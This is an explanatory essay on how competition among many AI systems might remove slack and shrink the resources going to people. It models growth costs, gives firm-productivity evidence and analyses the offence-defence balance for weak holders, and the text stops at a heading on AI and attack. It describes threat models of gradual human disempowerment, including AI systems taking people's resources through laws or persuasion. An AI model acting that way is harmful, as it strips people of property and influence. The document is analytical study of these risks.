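# Conditions that preserve slack in a multipolar AI economy

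## What is slack, and why might competition among AI systems remove it?

Researchers who study the long-term effects of artificial intelligence often distinguish two kinds of future. In one, a single power, such as a world government or a dominant AI system, can set rules for everybody. In the other, many AI systems, firms and states compete, and none can set rules for the rest. The second avoids the risk of a single bad ruler, but several philosophers and economists have seen a slower danger in it. If some AI systems spend resources on people and others spend none, the ones that spend none may grow faster, until they hold almost everything and nobody has a surplus to give away. This could happen even if no system were hostile to people, as long as supporting people takes resources.

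### The terms

Slack means the resources a system holds beyond what it must spend to survive and keep its position against rivals. If a café pays its rent and wages, matches the prices of the café across the road, and has £500 left at the end of the month, that £500 is slack. The owner can spend it on cakes for the local school without losing the business. On LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and AI, slack is usually defined more broadly as the absence of binding constraints on behaviour. *Another Look at Slack* explains "binding" with an old quip about a law that forbids rich and poor alike to sleep under bridges, which changes nothing for a person who owns a house. Spare resources, like the house, can keep a constraint from binding. The narrower definition is more useful here because AI systems would compete for resources.

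A multipolar world has many independent powers, none able to set the rules for the rest. A street of twenty cafés is multipolar if no landlord or council fixes the opening hours. Suppose Parliament repeals a law that closed them all on Sundays. Each owner has more freedom, but once one café opens on Sundays, the others may have to follow. They would then all lose their day off, while their total sales stayed about the same. *Another Look at Slack* notes that lifting a constraint can leave people with less slack, because it allows them to compete by giving up slack, and competition then forces them to do so.

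A population is in a Malthusian condition, named after the English economist Thomas Malthus, when it has grown until income per member only covers the cost of staying alive (or, for software, of running). Rabbits on a small island without foxes reach this condition within a few years, because they breed until each has just enough grass to survive. If a wet spring produces more grass, the number of rabbits grows until each again has just enough.

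Selection is the change in a population's make-up that happens because some types grow or survive better than others. If a gardener mows a lawn every week, after some years it is full of daisies and clover, which flower below the blade, while taller plants are cut before they can seed. The mix of plants changes without any individual plant changing how it grows.

The human share is the resources that go to living people or to what people value. It can be a fixed amount or a fraction of the whole. A pensioner who receives £1,000 a month from a company has a fixed amount, while a shareholder with 1% of its stock has a fraction. If the company grows a thousandfold, the pensioner is no poorer, but the pension becomes a negligible part of the company's spending. A reason to expect the fraction to shrink is therefore not always a reason to expect the amount to shrink.

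### The argument step by step

Two hypothetical AI systems have the same hardware, skills and income. One, the human-sparing system, spends part of its income on people, for example on food and hospitals. The other, the lean system, spends nothing on them. Both invest the rest in growth by adding chips, power stations and copies of themselves. The lean system has more left to invest, so it grows faster. Because growth compounds, even a small difference in rate, if it lasts long enough, leaves the lean system and its copies with nearly everything. The larger the share of income spent on people, the sooner this happens.

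So far the argument concerns only shares of the total. The human-sparing system may still be growing, and the people it supports may get richer every year even as their share shrinks. The surplus disappears only when resources run short. Once every good site for a power station has an owner, growth means bidding for what others hold, and lean systems will bid up the price of a site until it equals everything a lean system can earn there. A human-sparing tenant earns the same but has the added expense of supporting people, so it runs at a loss and must either drop them or shrink. The lean systems end up without slack too, in a Malthusian condition. An owner that nobody can dislodge avoids this, since it pays no rent and need not sell, which is one reason much of the later argument concerns defence.

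*Studies On Slack* (2020), by the blogger Scott Alexander, calls total competition Moloch and its total absence Slack, a term it credits to the writer Zvi Mowshowitz. In one of the essay's biological thought experiments, a solar flare hits a planet once an eon and kills every animal without a magnetic shield. Having the shield raises an animal's energy needs by 1%, so unshielded animals outcompete shielded ones during the long gap between flares. By the time the next flare comes, only a few new mutants have the shield, and every other animal dies. Competition has removed a trait that would have saved the whole population, because the trait was a slight disadvantage until the flare came. No animal can fix this alone, since one that chose to compete less would lose.

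These animals are invented, but *Studies On Slack* also describes one laboratory case, in which scientists divided insects into groups, killed off any group that grew too large and rewarded the groups that stayed small. They hoped to breed insects with smaller families, but they bred cannibals instead, because an insect that ate its neighbours' young could keep a large family of its own without raising the group's total. The experiment shows that selection can meet a target in a way the experimenters had not thought to prevent, but because it involved insects, it is little guide to how fast anything similar would happen among AI systems.

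### What has to be true

The argument depends on four assumptions. One is that systems differ in how much they spend on people, because selection can't favor lower spending if they all spend the same. This requirement is easy to meet, since one system among thousands that spends less than the rest is enough to start the process.

Goals must also pass from a system to its copies and successors. Software copies well, so this condition seems easy to meet, but faithful copying would also preserve human-sparing goals. In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Guive Assadi points out that advanced AI systems need not age or die, that error correction could preserve very complex values indefinitely, and that a civilisation could reset a system whose goals had drifted. A human-sparing lineage could then stay human-sparing for as long as it lasted, though faster-growing systems might still displace it.

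Resources must be scarce for competition to remove slack, because slow growers come to no harm where there is unclaimed land for everyone.

The remaining assumption is that nobody enforces common rules. *Studies On Slack* compares foxes with the cells of a body. Foxes have no common rules, so they overbreed, eat most of the rabbits and starve. Each cell would also leave more descendants if it divided as fast as it could, as cancer cells do, but the cells share a genome that limits division, and an immune system kills many of those that exceed the limit. Countries and companies resemble the body more than the foxes, because they can jail or fire people who break the rules, and competition between groups tends to favour the groups with better rules. A multipolar AI economy might well have good rules inside each bloc and none between blocs, in which case the competitive pressure would fall on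 the blocs rather than on their members.

Alexander also gives a reason to doubt that the leanest competitor always wins. Suppose that an eye needs three parts, that each part requires an animal to eat 1% more food, and that the parts are useless until all three are in place. Under total competition the eye never evolves, because the first animal with one part loses to its neighbours. If competition is looser, all three parts can accumulate, and animals with eyes then beat everyone else. Alexander sees the same pattern in Bell Labs, which invented the transistor while its parent company had a monopoly. So some slack can make a competitor stronger. This is only a limited reason to expect slack to benefit people, because a lean system can fund long-term research as easily as one that spares humans. One commenter on the essay objected that slack alone doesn't lead to useful discoveries, because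 useless directions vastly outnumber good ones. Similarly, slack makes spending on people possible, but a system with no interest in people will spend its slack on something else.

### When people stop paying their way

The comparison of lean and human-sparing systems also depends on the premise that money spent on people brings no return. For most of history this was false, because employers needed people's work, and an employer who starved the staff would soon have gone out of business.

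Nick Bostrom's *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004) warned that minds with a taste for art, play or friendship could lose out to minds that cared only for reproducing, and proposed a single coordinating power as the remedy. Alexander's *Meditations on Moloch* (2014) collected everyday examples of the same problem, such as fish farmers who pollute the lake they share because any farmer who pays for a filter earns less than the others. Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) added the economics of labour. *Superintelligence 17*, a reading-group summary of its eleventh chapter, defines a multipolar scenario as one in which no single agent takes over the world. If cheap substitutes for human workers then arrive quickly, with little regulation and strong property rights, wages fall to about the price of the substitutes, perhaps below what a human needs to live. Capital, which includes the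 AI systems, earns all the income. People who own capital become very rich, and the rest may depend on charity or redistribution. If every new mind can draw on a common pool of resources, the population grows until the pool limits it, because selection favours whoever reproduces most. Bostrom's solution is to require parents to endow their offspring from their own wealth.

In this picture humans keep a share, a large one for some people, but they keep it through ownership, which depends on strong property rights enforced as a common rule. Without an enforcer, human owners would keep their capital only if they, or systems acting for them, could defend it. Not everyone accepts that wages would fall. *Superintelligence 17* quotes the economist Tyler Cowen, who expects smart machines to remain complements to human work, with wealthy people employing others as something like motivational coaches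 and personal servants. The summary replies that once a machine can do everything a person can, it is hard to see how the person could earn more than the machine costs to run.

Jan Kulveit and colleagues extended the argument from wages to institutions in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). States attend to their citizens partly because they need taxes and soldiers, and firms treat workers and customers decently partly because they need labour and sales. When AI systems can supply these things, a state or firm that keeps looking after people bears a cost that its rivals avoid. People could then lose influence gradually, without any AI system seizing power. Selection here acts on institutions and does not require the AI systems to have goals of their own.

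### Present abundance as evidence

The modern world looks quite different. In the three decades before Bostrom (2009), world output grew by about 3% a year and population growth slowed to just over 1%, so income per head was rising fast. Malthus had not foreseen that people in rich countries would choose to have fewer children. Inefficient practices survive too. Assadi notes that many countries restrict nuclear power more heavily than fossil fuels, although nuclear power is generally safer, and that some constitutions and religions have lasted for centuries without any obvious competitive advantage.

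Assadi nonetheless thinks the abundance may be temporary. If a fixed stock of resources can yield only so much wealth, income per head must stop rising at some point, and population growth can then bring it back down to subsistence. Technological change may also be hiding the pressure, because conditions now change before selection has had time to weed out the practices that are disadvantageous under them. If technology ever stabilizes, selection will have that time.

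The economist Robin Hanson called the present the "dream time" in a 2009 essay. In *Dreamtime Drift*, written fifteen years later, he recalls claiming that our distant ancestors and distant descendants both live in more fragmented worlds than ours, with slower growth and incomes closer to subsistence. People in rich countries can hold false beliefs and values that do nothing for survival, because wealth softens the consequences of their mistakes. Hanson also admits that he gave little thought to how painful a return to stronger selection might be.

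How far we can judge the future from the present depends largely on how fast populations reproduce. Human preferences about family size do not maximise the number of descendants, and Bostrom notes that biological evolution needs many generations to change such tendencies. With AI systems, there may be no such delay. On The Jim Rutt Show, a podcast, Hanson described software copies of human minds that factories could produce as fast as anyone wanted, until the copies' wages fell to near subsistence.

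### Three ways out, and a probability

Assadi calls the kind of outcome that all these writers describe an evolutionary future, in which competition between actors takes the world in a direction that almost no one would have chosen. The spread of farming is a precedent. Early farmers were more malnourished and diseased than hunter-gatherers, but farming fed more people from the same land, and the larger groups won the fights over territory. Over thousands of years, hunter-gatherers moved away, died or took up farming. An evolutionary future is not bad by definition, and Assadi notes that writers on the subject disagree about how good or bad it would be.

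Assadi lists three things that could keep competition from removing slack. First, a world government could ban practices that are profitable but unwanted, though it would also raise the risk of a global tyranny. Second, independent powers could coordinate strongly enough to restrict such practices by agreement, as governments did with chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Coordination is harder when the parties cannot commit to keeping their promises, and Assadi is unconvinced that AI systems will be able to prove their good faith by showing each other their code, since they may understand it no better than people understand their own brains. Third, a strong defensive advantage could let a group ignore its competitors and live as it liked, as some remote islanders once did.

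If an evolutionary future is inevitable when all three are missing, its probability has a lower bound:

P(evolutionary future) ≥ P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination, given no world government) × P(no strong defensive advantage, given neither of the others)

Assadi gives no numbers, but suppose someone thinks it 70% likely that there will be no world government, 60% likely that coordination will then fail too, and 50% likely that defence will have no strong advantage if both fail. The product is 21%. To get it below 1%, they would need to give each way out about an 80% chance of succeeding if the earlier ones failed. The bound also assumes that humanity neither dies out nor loses control to AI beforehand. With a 10% chance that one of these happens, 21% becomes about 19%. It is only a lower bound, because a way out can exist and still not work. For example, a world government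 might last a million years and then break up into competing states.

The weakest part of this estimate is the assumption that an evolutionary future is inevitable if all three conditions fail. Assadi finds it difficult to see what else could prevent one, but if something else could, 21% is too high. For example, if other conditions had a 30% chance of holding off competition after all three had failed, the estimate would fall to about 15%.

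Coordination, with or without a world government, is a separate way to preserve slack and has its own large literature. The five conditions below could preserve slack even among rivals who never agree on anything, and only one, defence, is on Assadi's list. An advantage for defenders would let a weaker holder keep its resources, because an attacker would have to use far more resources than the defender. The speed of light limits how fast anyone can reach new resources or distant rivals, which might keep competitors apart or might start a race for the outer edge of settlement. Slow replication would limit population growth, so income per member could stay above the cost of running. With diminishing returns, each additional unit of resources would add less to a large holder's growth or power, so small holders would fall behind more slowly. AI systems with bounded wants would eventually gain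 almost nothing they valued from further resources, so they would have little reason to take what people hold.

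## How quickly does the cost of supporting people reduce a system's share?

The benefit of each of these five conditions depends on how fast a human-sparing system would fall behind without it. The system would hardly need protection if it lost 1% of its relative size in a million years, but it would need a great deal if it lost half in a decade. Three formulas cover the main cases: a cost that grows with the system, a cost that stays fixed, and competition for holdings after growth has ended. They are original illustrations based on simple growth arithmetic, not forecasts or results from the literature, and they leave out luck, war and differences in skill.

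### A cost that grows with the system

Suppose that a lean system and a human-sparing one begin with the same resources, and that the human-sparing system spends a fraction f of its surplus on people. If the lean system grows at a rate g, the human-sparing system grows at (1 − f)g. By the time the lean system has multiplied its resources by G, the human-sparing system has multiplied its own by only G^(1 − f), so

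relative size of the human-sparing system = G^(−f)

A system that spends 10% of its growth on people doubles nine times in the time it takes a rival that spends nothing on them to double ten times. If both started at the same size, the system is then half as large as its rival. A system that spends 1% falls one doubling behind only after the rival has doubled a hundred times.

An economy could not double a hundred times within the solar system. People now use energy at a rate of about 2 × 10^13 watts, and the Sun gives off about 4 × 10^26 watts, which is 10^13 (ten trillion) times as much to the nearest power of ten. An economy that grew by that factor would double about 43 times. The table shows the result for three levels of spending. The smallest is roughly the fraction of the Sun's light that falls on Earth.

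| Fraction of growth spent on people | Size relative to a lean rival that has grown 10^13-fold | Final yearly spending on people, as a percentage of what the rival then reinvests |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.05 | 0.5% |
| 1% | 0.74 | 0.74% |
| 5 × 10^−10 | 0.99999998 | 0.00000005% |

If human-sparing systems began with half of all resources, they would end with about 5% at the first level of spending and 43% at the second. At the third, their loss would be too small to measure.

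The formula does not include time. At 3% a year, roughly the recent growth rate of the world economy, growth by a factor of 10^13 would take about a thousand years. An economy that doubled every year would take 43 years. The human-sparing system ends up at the same relative size in both cases, so faster growth makes the loss happen sooner but does not make it larger.

Even the system that spends 10% has grown about 500-billion-fold by the end, and its spending on people has grown with it. But the last column of the table shows that it finishes by giving people less than the system that spends 1%, because its higher spending slows its growth so much. People do receive more from it in the early years. For growth of G = 10^13, people's final income is highest when the fraction spent on them is 1/ln G, or about 3.3%.

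### A cost that stays fixed

Supporting people need not take a constant fraction of a system's growth. Eight billion people who live as people do now need about the same amount of food and electricity whether the AI economy around them is ten times the size of today's or a million times. Let X be a system's total resources and c the amount that it sets aside for people. Only the remainder produces growth, so the yearly increase in X is

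X′ = g(X − c)

If the system begins with X0, its resources after t years are c + (X0 − c)e^(gt). A lean rival that began with the same amount has X0·e^(gt). Dividing the first by the second gives

relative size = 1 − c/X0 + (c/X0)e^(−gt)

The last term shrinks towards zero as the years pass, so the relative loss approaches c/X0 and stops there, however long growth continues.

Suppose that both systems begin with 100 units, and that one keeps 10 for people while the other, the lean system, keeps none. When the lean system reaches 200, 400 and 800 units, the other has 190, 370 and 730. It falls from 95% of the lean system's size to 92.5% and then about 91%, but never below 90%. The ten units slow its growth noticeably at the start, when they are a tenth of everything it has, and hardly at all later.

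The loss depends on X0, the system's size when it starts supporting people, so the same support causes a smaller loss if it begins later. Suppose a system provides all the energy that people use today, 2 × 10^13 watts. If it controls ten times that amount when it starts, it ends up 10% smaller than its lean rival, and if it controls a thousand times that amount, it ends up 0.1% smaller. If it controls no more than people need, it can't grow at all.

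Supporting people is therefore most expensive while the AI economy is small and still on Earth. This is also when wages might first fall below what a person needs to live, and when people and AI systems would need the same land, water and power lines. A system could avoid most of the loss by delaying support until it was larger, but people would need food before then.

Support can also grow over time. If it grows at a rate h that is lower than g, the eventual loss is c/X0 multiplied by g/(g − h). In an economy that grows by 30% a year, the eventual loss is only about 11% larger if support grows by 3% a year than if it never grows. If support grows at half the economy's rate, the loss doubles. In both cases people become richer every year, and the human-sparing system's relative loss still levels off. The loss would continue without limit only if support grew as fast as the lean economy.

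### Earth's share of sunlight

One fixed amount that matters a great deal to people is the sunlight that reaches Earth. From the Sun, Earth looks like a disc with a radius R of 6,371 km, so it blocks an area of πR². By the time sunlight has travelled the distance d from the Sun to Earth, about 149.6 million km, it has spread over a sphere with an area of 4πd². Earth's fraction is the first area divided by the second:

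πR² / 4πd² = (R/2d)² ≈ 4.5 × 10^−10

This is about one part in 2.2 billion. It is still a great deal of energy, roughly 9,000 times what people use today.

A system that has surrounded the Sun with solar collectors could leave Earth its sunlight by giving up less than a billionth of its energy. Giving up that fraction throughout its growth would barely reduce its share, as the last row of the table shows. The true loss would be somewhat higher, because the system would also have to keep the collectors' waste heat from warming the planet. A system that has not yet left Earth would have to give up nearly all the sunlight available to it. How much a system loses by leaving people their sunlight therefore depends heavily on when it first has to make the choice. Whether AI systems would accept even the smaller loss is disputed, and is part of the question of whether their wants are bounded.

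### When growth ends

Once every resource has an owner, lean systems can go on gaining only if holdings still change hands, by sale, debt or force. Let s be the fraction by which the human-sparing system falls behind each year. After t years,

relative size = e^(−st)

With s at 0.001, or 0.1% a year, the relative size halves about every 700 years. After 10,000 years it is e^(−10), or about one part in 22,000. A system that spends 1% of its growth on people keeps three quarters of its relative size while the economy grows ten-trillion-fold, but could then lose nearly all of what remains in a few thousand years of stagnation. Physical limits bound G but do not bound t in the same way. Because the total no longer grows, people lose in absolute terms as well as relative ones.

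s depends on how often holdings come up for contest and how much higher costs reduce a system's chance of winning them. Suppose a tenth of all power station sites come up for lease each year, and human-sparing systems can afford to bid 1% less than lean ones. If bidding is erratic, they might win 1% fewer leases than their size would predict, so s is a tenth of 1%, or 0.001. If every lease goes to the highest bidder, they lose every lease that comes up, and their holdings halve in about seven years.

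A fixed amount of support does little harm while a system grows, but it does more harm as the system shrinks because it takes a larger fraction of what remains, which increases the system's disadvantage. For example, a small holder under the erratic bidding described above might begin by spending 1% of its resources on people. If it cuts its support in proportion as it shrinks, it has about 37% of its original holdings after 1,000 years. If it keeps the support fixed, it loses about a thousandth of its original holdings every year, and after about 1,000 years it has nothing beyond what the people are using.

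A system can still bear a very small cost. If every site came up for lease every year and bidding were equally erratic, a system with a disadvantage of 5 × 10^−10 would take more than a billion years to lose half its relative size.

A condition can therefore protect the human share by lowering the cost, shortening the contest, or making holdings secure. Lowering the cost helps most at the start, when support is a large part of what a system owns. A shorter contest means either less total growth (a smaller G) or fewer years in which anyone can take what others hold. Secure holdings matter most after growth ends, because they bring s to zero and fix everyone's share. A system that had spent 1% of its growth on people would then keep its 0.74 for as long as its holdings stayed secure.

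### Inefficient firms that survive

All three formulas assume that a system with higher costs loses share to its rivals. Competition between firms is the best-documented test of that assumption. A more productive plant can undercut its rivals and take their customers (Syverson 2004). If nothing interrupted this process, every surviving plant would be as productive as the best one.

In real industries, by contrast, productivity varies widely between producers. Syverson's *What Determines Productivity?* (2010), a survey of the research, reports differences in total factor productivity, which is the output a plant gets from a given quantity of labour, machinery and materials. Within narrowly defined American manufacturing industries, the plant at the 90th percentile made on average 1.92 times as much as the plant at the 10th percentile from the same measured inputs. In China and India the ratio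 was more than five to one. The weaker American plant therefore made 48% less than the stronger one, a much larger handicap than spending 1% on people.

The productivity gap between businesses has not closed with time. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Dispersion Statistics on Productivity* (2024) cover 86 American manufacturing industries. In the average industry, the plant at the 75th percentile of productivity was about 1.59 times as productive as the plant at the 25th in 1987, and 1.70 times in 2021. Small plants account for part of the increase, since the ratio rose only from 1.58 to 1.63 when the statisticians gave larger plants more weight. *National Chains and Trends in Retail Productivity Dispersion* (2025), a US Census Bureau working paper, found that the gap between the least productive stores and those in the middle also widened between 1987 and 2017.

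Some of this apparent waste is measurement error. Productivity is the part of output that measured inputs don't account for, so a plant with better machines or more skilled workers than the survey records looks more efficient than it is. Most surveys also record revenue rather than physical output, so a plant with little local competition can look productive because it charges high prices. However, Syverson notes that studies with data on physical quantities find even larger differences between plants, because efficient plants tend to charge less.

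The gap between good and bad plants can also last without the same plants staying at the bottom. In the studies that Syverson surveyed, between 60% and 80% of a plant's lead or lag in one year remained in the next. If 70% remained each year, a 10% lag would shrink to less than 2% after five years. New differences keep appearing as old ones fade, so the overall spread stays wide. A system that always supported people would have a permanent lag, so the survival of plants with temporary lags is weaker evidence that such a system would survive.

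Competition shrinks or closes inefficient businesses, but slowly. Nearly every study in Syverson's survey that looked at survival found that more productive businesses were more likely to stay open. *Changing Business Dynamism and Productivity* (Decker, Haltiwanger and colleagues, 2018) measured the effect of productivity on growth, using about two million yearly records of American manufacturing plants from 1981 to 2010. It compared the average plant in an industry with one whose productivity was one standard deviation higher, or about 1.5 times as high, and measured how much faster employment grew at the more productive plant over the following year, counting closures as negative growth.

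In high-tech industries in the 1980s, a more productive plant grew 13 percentage points faster than a less productive one if it belonged to a young firm, and 6 points faster if it belonged to an older firm. By the 2000s, these advantages had fallen to 9 and 3 points. Differences in productivity had not narrowed, so Decker and colleagues concluded that it had probably become costlier or harder for firms to expand and contract. Selection between firms can therefore weaken within a generation, even in a fast-moving industry.

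These results give a rough estimate of s in an ordinary market. If the effect scales down in proportion, a 1% disadvantage in productivity lowers a plant's growth by between 0.075 and 0.4 percentage points a year. The lower figure comes from older high-tech firms in the 2000s and the higher one from young firms in the 1990s, when the better plants grew 16 points faster. This puts s between about 0.0008 and 0.004, and the disadvantaged plant's relative size would halve in roughly 170 to 900 years. With a 10% disadvantage, it would halve in roughly 16 to 90 years. The value of 0.001 used above is therefore near the low end of the range for high-tech manufacturing, and far below the value for a perfect auction, in which holdings halve in seven years.

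The estimate is crude. Nobody knows whether customers and investors respond to a gap of 1% in the same proportion as to a gap of 50%, and they may not notice the smaller gap at all. But the calculation might understate the damage from a permanent cost, because most of the differences in these data were temporary, and firms have less reason to expand or contract in response to a difference that will soon disappear.

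### Why weak firms last, and whether AI systems would

For AI systems, the reason inefficient firms survive matters more than the size of the efficiency gap between firms. One explanation is that customers do not treat products as interchangeable, and a low-cost firm can take over a market only if its rivals' customers are willing to switch. A restaurant with a wasteful kitchen can keep its regulars because they like the place or live next door. Syverson examined this explanation in the 2004 article.

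Management is another. Bloom and Van Reenen (2007), in *Measuring and Explaining Management Practices Across Firms and Countries*, surveyed 732 medium-sized firms in the United States, France, Germany and the United Kingdom. Better-managed firms were more productive, more profitable and more likely to survive. Yet the survey also found a long tail of extremely badly managed firms, which were more common where competition was weak. Scur, Ohlmacher and Van Reenen (2024) found that good management and large size were more strongly linked in countries with more open markets, which suggests that competition lets the better firms grow.

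A much larger follow-up, *Management and Firm Dynamism* (Bloom, Hartley and colleagues, 2025), shows that good management practice spreads slowly, even when a firm buys a plant outright. It used American census surveys of about 32,000 manufacturing plants in each round and interviews at more than 11,000 firms in 34 countries. Well-managed firms opened, bought, closed and sold more plants than other firms did, and on balance they expanded. When a plant changed hands, its management score moved towards the new owner's, but over five years it closed only about 31% of the gap between the two owners.

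Bloom and colleagues also built a model of these firms and fitted it to the census data. When they made customers less sensitive to price, which weakens competition, total output fell by 10% because badly managed plants closed more slowly and well-managed ones expanded more slowly. In the surveys, too, weak firms lasted longer where there was less competition.

AI systems would lack several of these protections. An AI system can copy a better program in minutes, whereas a factory must retrain hundreds of people to change its habits. Electricity and computing power are also more interchangeable than restaurant meals, so buyers might switch suppliers for a small saving. In such markets s could be well above anything in the manufacturing data. The years it takes to build a power station or chip factory would still cause delays for a while, as would long contracts that tie buyers to one supplier.

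The cost of supporting people would also be easier to identify and cut than the cost of bad management. A badly managed firm may not know what it is doing wrong, and even its competitors may not know why they do better. Spending on people would be visible in a system's accounts, and a rival could avoid it without any special skill. The survival of inefficient firms is therefore good evidence that large costs can persist under competition for decades, but weaker evidence that a cost would persist if every competitor knew how to cut it.

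## When can a weaker holder keep its resources against stronger rivals?

Once growth ends, human-sparing systems and people who live off property keep what they have only if nobody can take it. Today courts and police protect small owners from large ones. In a multipolar world, small owners would have to ensure that robbing them takes more resources than it yields. Whether they can depends on the offence-defence balance, which is the amount of resources an attacker needs to overcome each unit a defender uses.

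### What the balance measures

Political scientists developed the idea to explain wars between states. Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation under the Security Dilemma*, started from the fact that the steps a state takes to make itself safer, such as raising a bigger army, tend to make its neighbours less safe. The problem is milder when defence has the advantage. If a dollar of forts can stop three dollars of artillery, a state can answer a rival's build-up with a smaller one of its own, and the arms race eventually stops. If attack is cheaper, both sides have to keep spending. Jervis separately asked whether a state gains by striking first, given the forces both sides already have. If two countries with equal air forces keep their planes in the open, whoever attacks first can destroy the other's planes on the ground. Concrete shelters reduce that advantage, so countries that use them may stay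 at peace for decades.

The offense-defense balance has proved hard to define. Glaser and Kaufmann, in *What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and How Can We Measure It?*, define it as the cost of the forces an attacker needs to take territory, divided by the cost of the forces the defender has deployed. An attacker that needs $30 million of forces against a defender's $10 million faces a balance of three to one. Fearon (1997), in *The Offense-Defense Balance and War Since 1648*, warned that people often confuse this ratio with military strength. For example, Germany worked out how to use tanks before its rivals did and might have done just as well with them in defence, though tanks are usually said to have given attackers the advantage in the 1930s. By the 1970s, when both sides in the Cold War had tanks and knew how to use them, analysts generally thought that defenders in central Europe had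 the advantage.

Strong defence does not guarantee peace either. Fearon took long wars of attrition between equals as a sign of strong defence, and short, decisive wars as a sign of strong offence. By that measure, European defenders did better between 1648 and 1789 than between 1815 and 1914, yet wars were more common and bloodier in the earlier period. Fearon argues that strong defence let rulers fight at the edges of their territory with little risk of losing the capital. *Offense-defense theory*, a statistical study of wars and smaller military disputes, also casts doubt on the claim that the balance between offence and defence explains when wars happen. These results matter less to a weak holder than to a theorist of war, because the holder mainly needs to know whether it would lose its property. But they suggest that a well-defended holder could still spend a lot of time under attack.

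There may be no single balance between attack and defence to measure. The Course Correct, a blog, gives the example of a mountainous country with a small population. An invader might have to spend three times as much as the defender to take half the territory, but only as much as the defender to take all of it, because the defenders would be too few to cover every valley. The balance would be different if the mountainous country attacked its neighbour on the plain.

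### Deterrence and invulnerability

A simple illustration separates two kinds of safety. Suppose that a holder owns a share s of all resources (s now stands for a share, no longer for a yearly loss) and has put a fraction d of what it owns into defence. Each unit of defence costs an attacker k units to overcome. Taking the whole holding therefore costs kds and brings in s. The attack loses money when kds is greater than s, which simplifies to

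kd > 1

This is the deterrence threshold. A holder with a tenth of its property in defence passes it when k is above 10. The holder's size does not affect the threshold, because a smaller holder has weaker defences but is also a smaller prize.

To be safe from attackers who don't care about the cost, the holder needs far more. Everyone else together owns 1 − s, so all of them combined would fail only if

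kds > 1 − s

This is the invulnerability threshold, and it depends heavily on size. The table shows both thresholds for holders that put a tenth of their property into defence.

| Holder's share of all resources | Attack does not pay if k is above | All others combined fail if k is above |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 | 90 |
| 1% | 10 | 990 |
| 0.1% | 10 | 9,990 |
| 4.5 × 10^−10 (Earth's fraction of sunlight) | 10 | about 22 billion |

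An old military rule of thumb says that attackers need about three times the defender's strength at the point where they try to break through. If that ratio held overall (k = 3), deterrence would take more than a third of everything the holder owned. To be invulnerable, even a holder that put all its property into defence would need more than a quarter of the world's resources, which rules out any small holder. A weak holder can realistically hope to make attacks unprofitable, but can hardly hope to be safe from a determined coalition. Growth elsewhere makes invulnerability even harder to achieve. If everyone else grows tenfold while a holder with 0.1% of the world's resources stands still, the k it needs rises from 9,990 to 99,900.

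Deterrence also uses up slack. A holder must devote at least 1/k of its resources to deterrence, which leaves at most 1 − 1/k for everything else, including people. With k at 20, defence takes 5% of the holding. With k at 1.2 it takes 83%, and below 1 even the whole holding is not enough to deter. *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* finds a similar pattern in a model of two states that choose how much to arm and whether to attack. The states do best when defence is very strong, because a small army is then enough to keep the peace. They do worst when the balance is middling, because they must arm heavily and any war is large. When offence is very strong, wars are likely but short, and the states are somewhat better off than in the middling case. A slight advantage for defenders could therefore keep a human-sparing system alive but leave it almost nothing for people.

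### A balance that moves

The calculation treats k as a constant, but Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) showed in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* that k can change merely because both sides spend more. For example, a wall along half a country's border gives little protection, because an invader can go around it. Doubling the spending closes the gap and makes the wall far more than twice as useful. France's Maginot Line stopped short of the Belgian border, partly because of the cost, and the German army came through Belgium.

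Their model of software works in the same way. Suppose that a program contains N flaws. An attacker finds A of them and a defender finds D, each searching at random, and the defender fixes every flaw it finds. On average the attacker is left with

A × (N − D)/N

usable flaws. In a program with ten flaws, if each side finds one, the attacker has 0.9 on average. If each finds five, the attacker has 2.5. If each finds nine, the figure is back to 0.9, and if both find all ten it is zero. Better tools for both sides therefore help attackers at first and defenders later. Missile defence may have no such turning point. If an interceptor stops its target 80% of the time and both sides fire equal numbers, two missiles out of ten get through, and twenty out of a hundred. Garfinkel and Dafoe doubt that a ship could ever surround itself with a solid wall of interceptors, because they would get in each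 other's way.

Defences that work only when they are complete put small holders at a disadvantage. A square field one kilometre across needs four kilometres of fence to protect one square kilometre. A field ten kilometres across needs forty kilometres of fence to protect a hundred square kilometres, a tenth as much per square kilometre. So k may be lower for small holders, which would make it easier to take resources from them than the deterrence formula implies. Software is a partial exception because a single patch can protect everyone who runs the program, though somebody still has to install it.

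### Other ways the thresholds fail

Both the formula and the fence assume that the attacker wants only the holder's property. An attacker that fears the holder will grow into a rival, or that wants revenge, may attack even if it would lose more resources than it gains. Even pure expanders, which value only growth and the capture of resources, have a reason to avoid such a loss, because it would slow their growth.

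Weapons can also outlast the attack. An army might need three tanks for each of the defender's to win, but if it loses only one of the three, the attack may be profitable even when the simple formula implies otherwise. Missiles can be fired only once, whereas a method of breaking into a computer also works on the next victim. If such a method costs 1,000 units to develop and works on 1,000 small holders, robbing each one costs only one unit, so holders who would be safe individually can be worth robbing as a group.

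Surprise has a similar effect, because defences help only where the attack comes. Before the Normandy landings, the Allies spread false information about where they would land, and the German army had to guard many beaches at once. The Allies faced only a fraction of the troops that Germany had paid for.

A holder can lose its resources without being attacked. A court can cancel a title, a parliament can tax property away, and an owner can sign a ruinous contract. Physical and digital defenses prevent none of these. People may be most exposed to losses of this kind, since an AI system that was good at drafting laws and persuading people would not need to fight them to take their resources.

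### Farmers, foragers and islanders

A weaker holder can keep its resources without fortifications if stronger rivals can't reach them. Farmers displaced foragers across nearly all the good land on the continents, but Assadi points out that foragers on some remote islands escaped because nobody could sail well enough to reach them. The Andamanese, in the Indian Ocean, may be an example, and a few of them still live by foraging.

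In the model's terms, the islanders had an enormous k and spent almost nothing on defence because the sea protected them. They could do nothing to keep k high, though, and it fell when other people built better ships. Indian law now forbids outsiders to land on North Sentinel Island, whose people are among the remaining foragers, so their protection now comes partly from a far stronger power rather than from the sea alone. Distance seems to have helped in Europe too. Fearon notes that since 1648 states that share a border have been much more likely to fight each other than states that don't. It is unclear whether astronomical distances would protect a settlement better than an ocean does.

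Arguments from long-run averages can overlook permanent losses like that of the mainland foragers, who had no chance to recover. The writer Maxwell Tabarrok has argued that the balance between offence and defence rarely changes much, because death rates in war show no clear trend over the centuries. *Thoughts on "The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes"* replies that a group conquered during a brief period of strong offence stays conquered, whatever happens to the balance afterwards. It adds that Russia, Canada, China and the United States now control about 30% of the world's land, whereas the four strongest groups of 100,000 years ago almost certainly controlled far less than 1%.

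### Does AI favour attackers?

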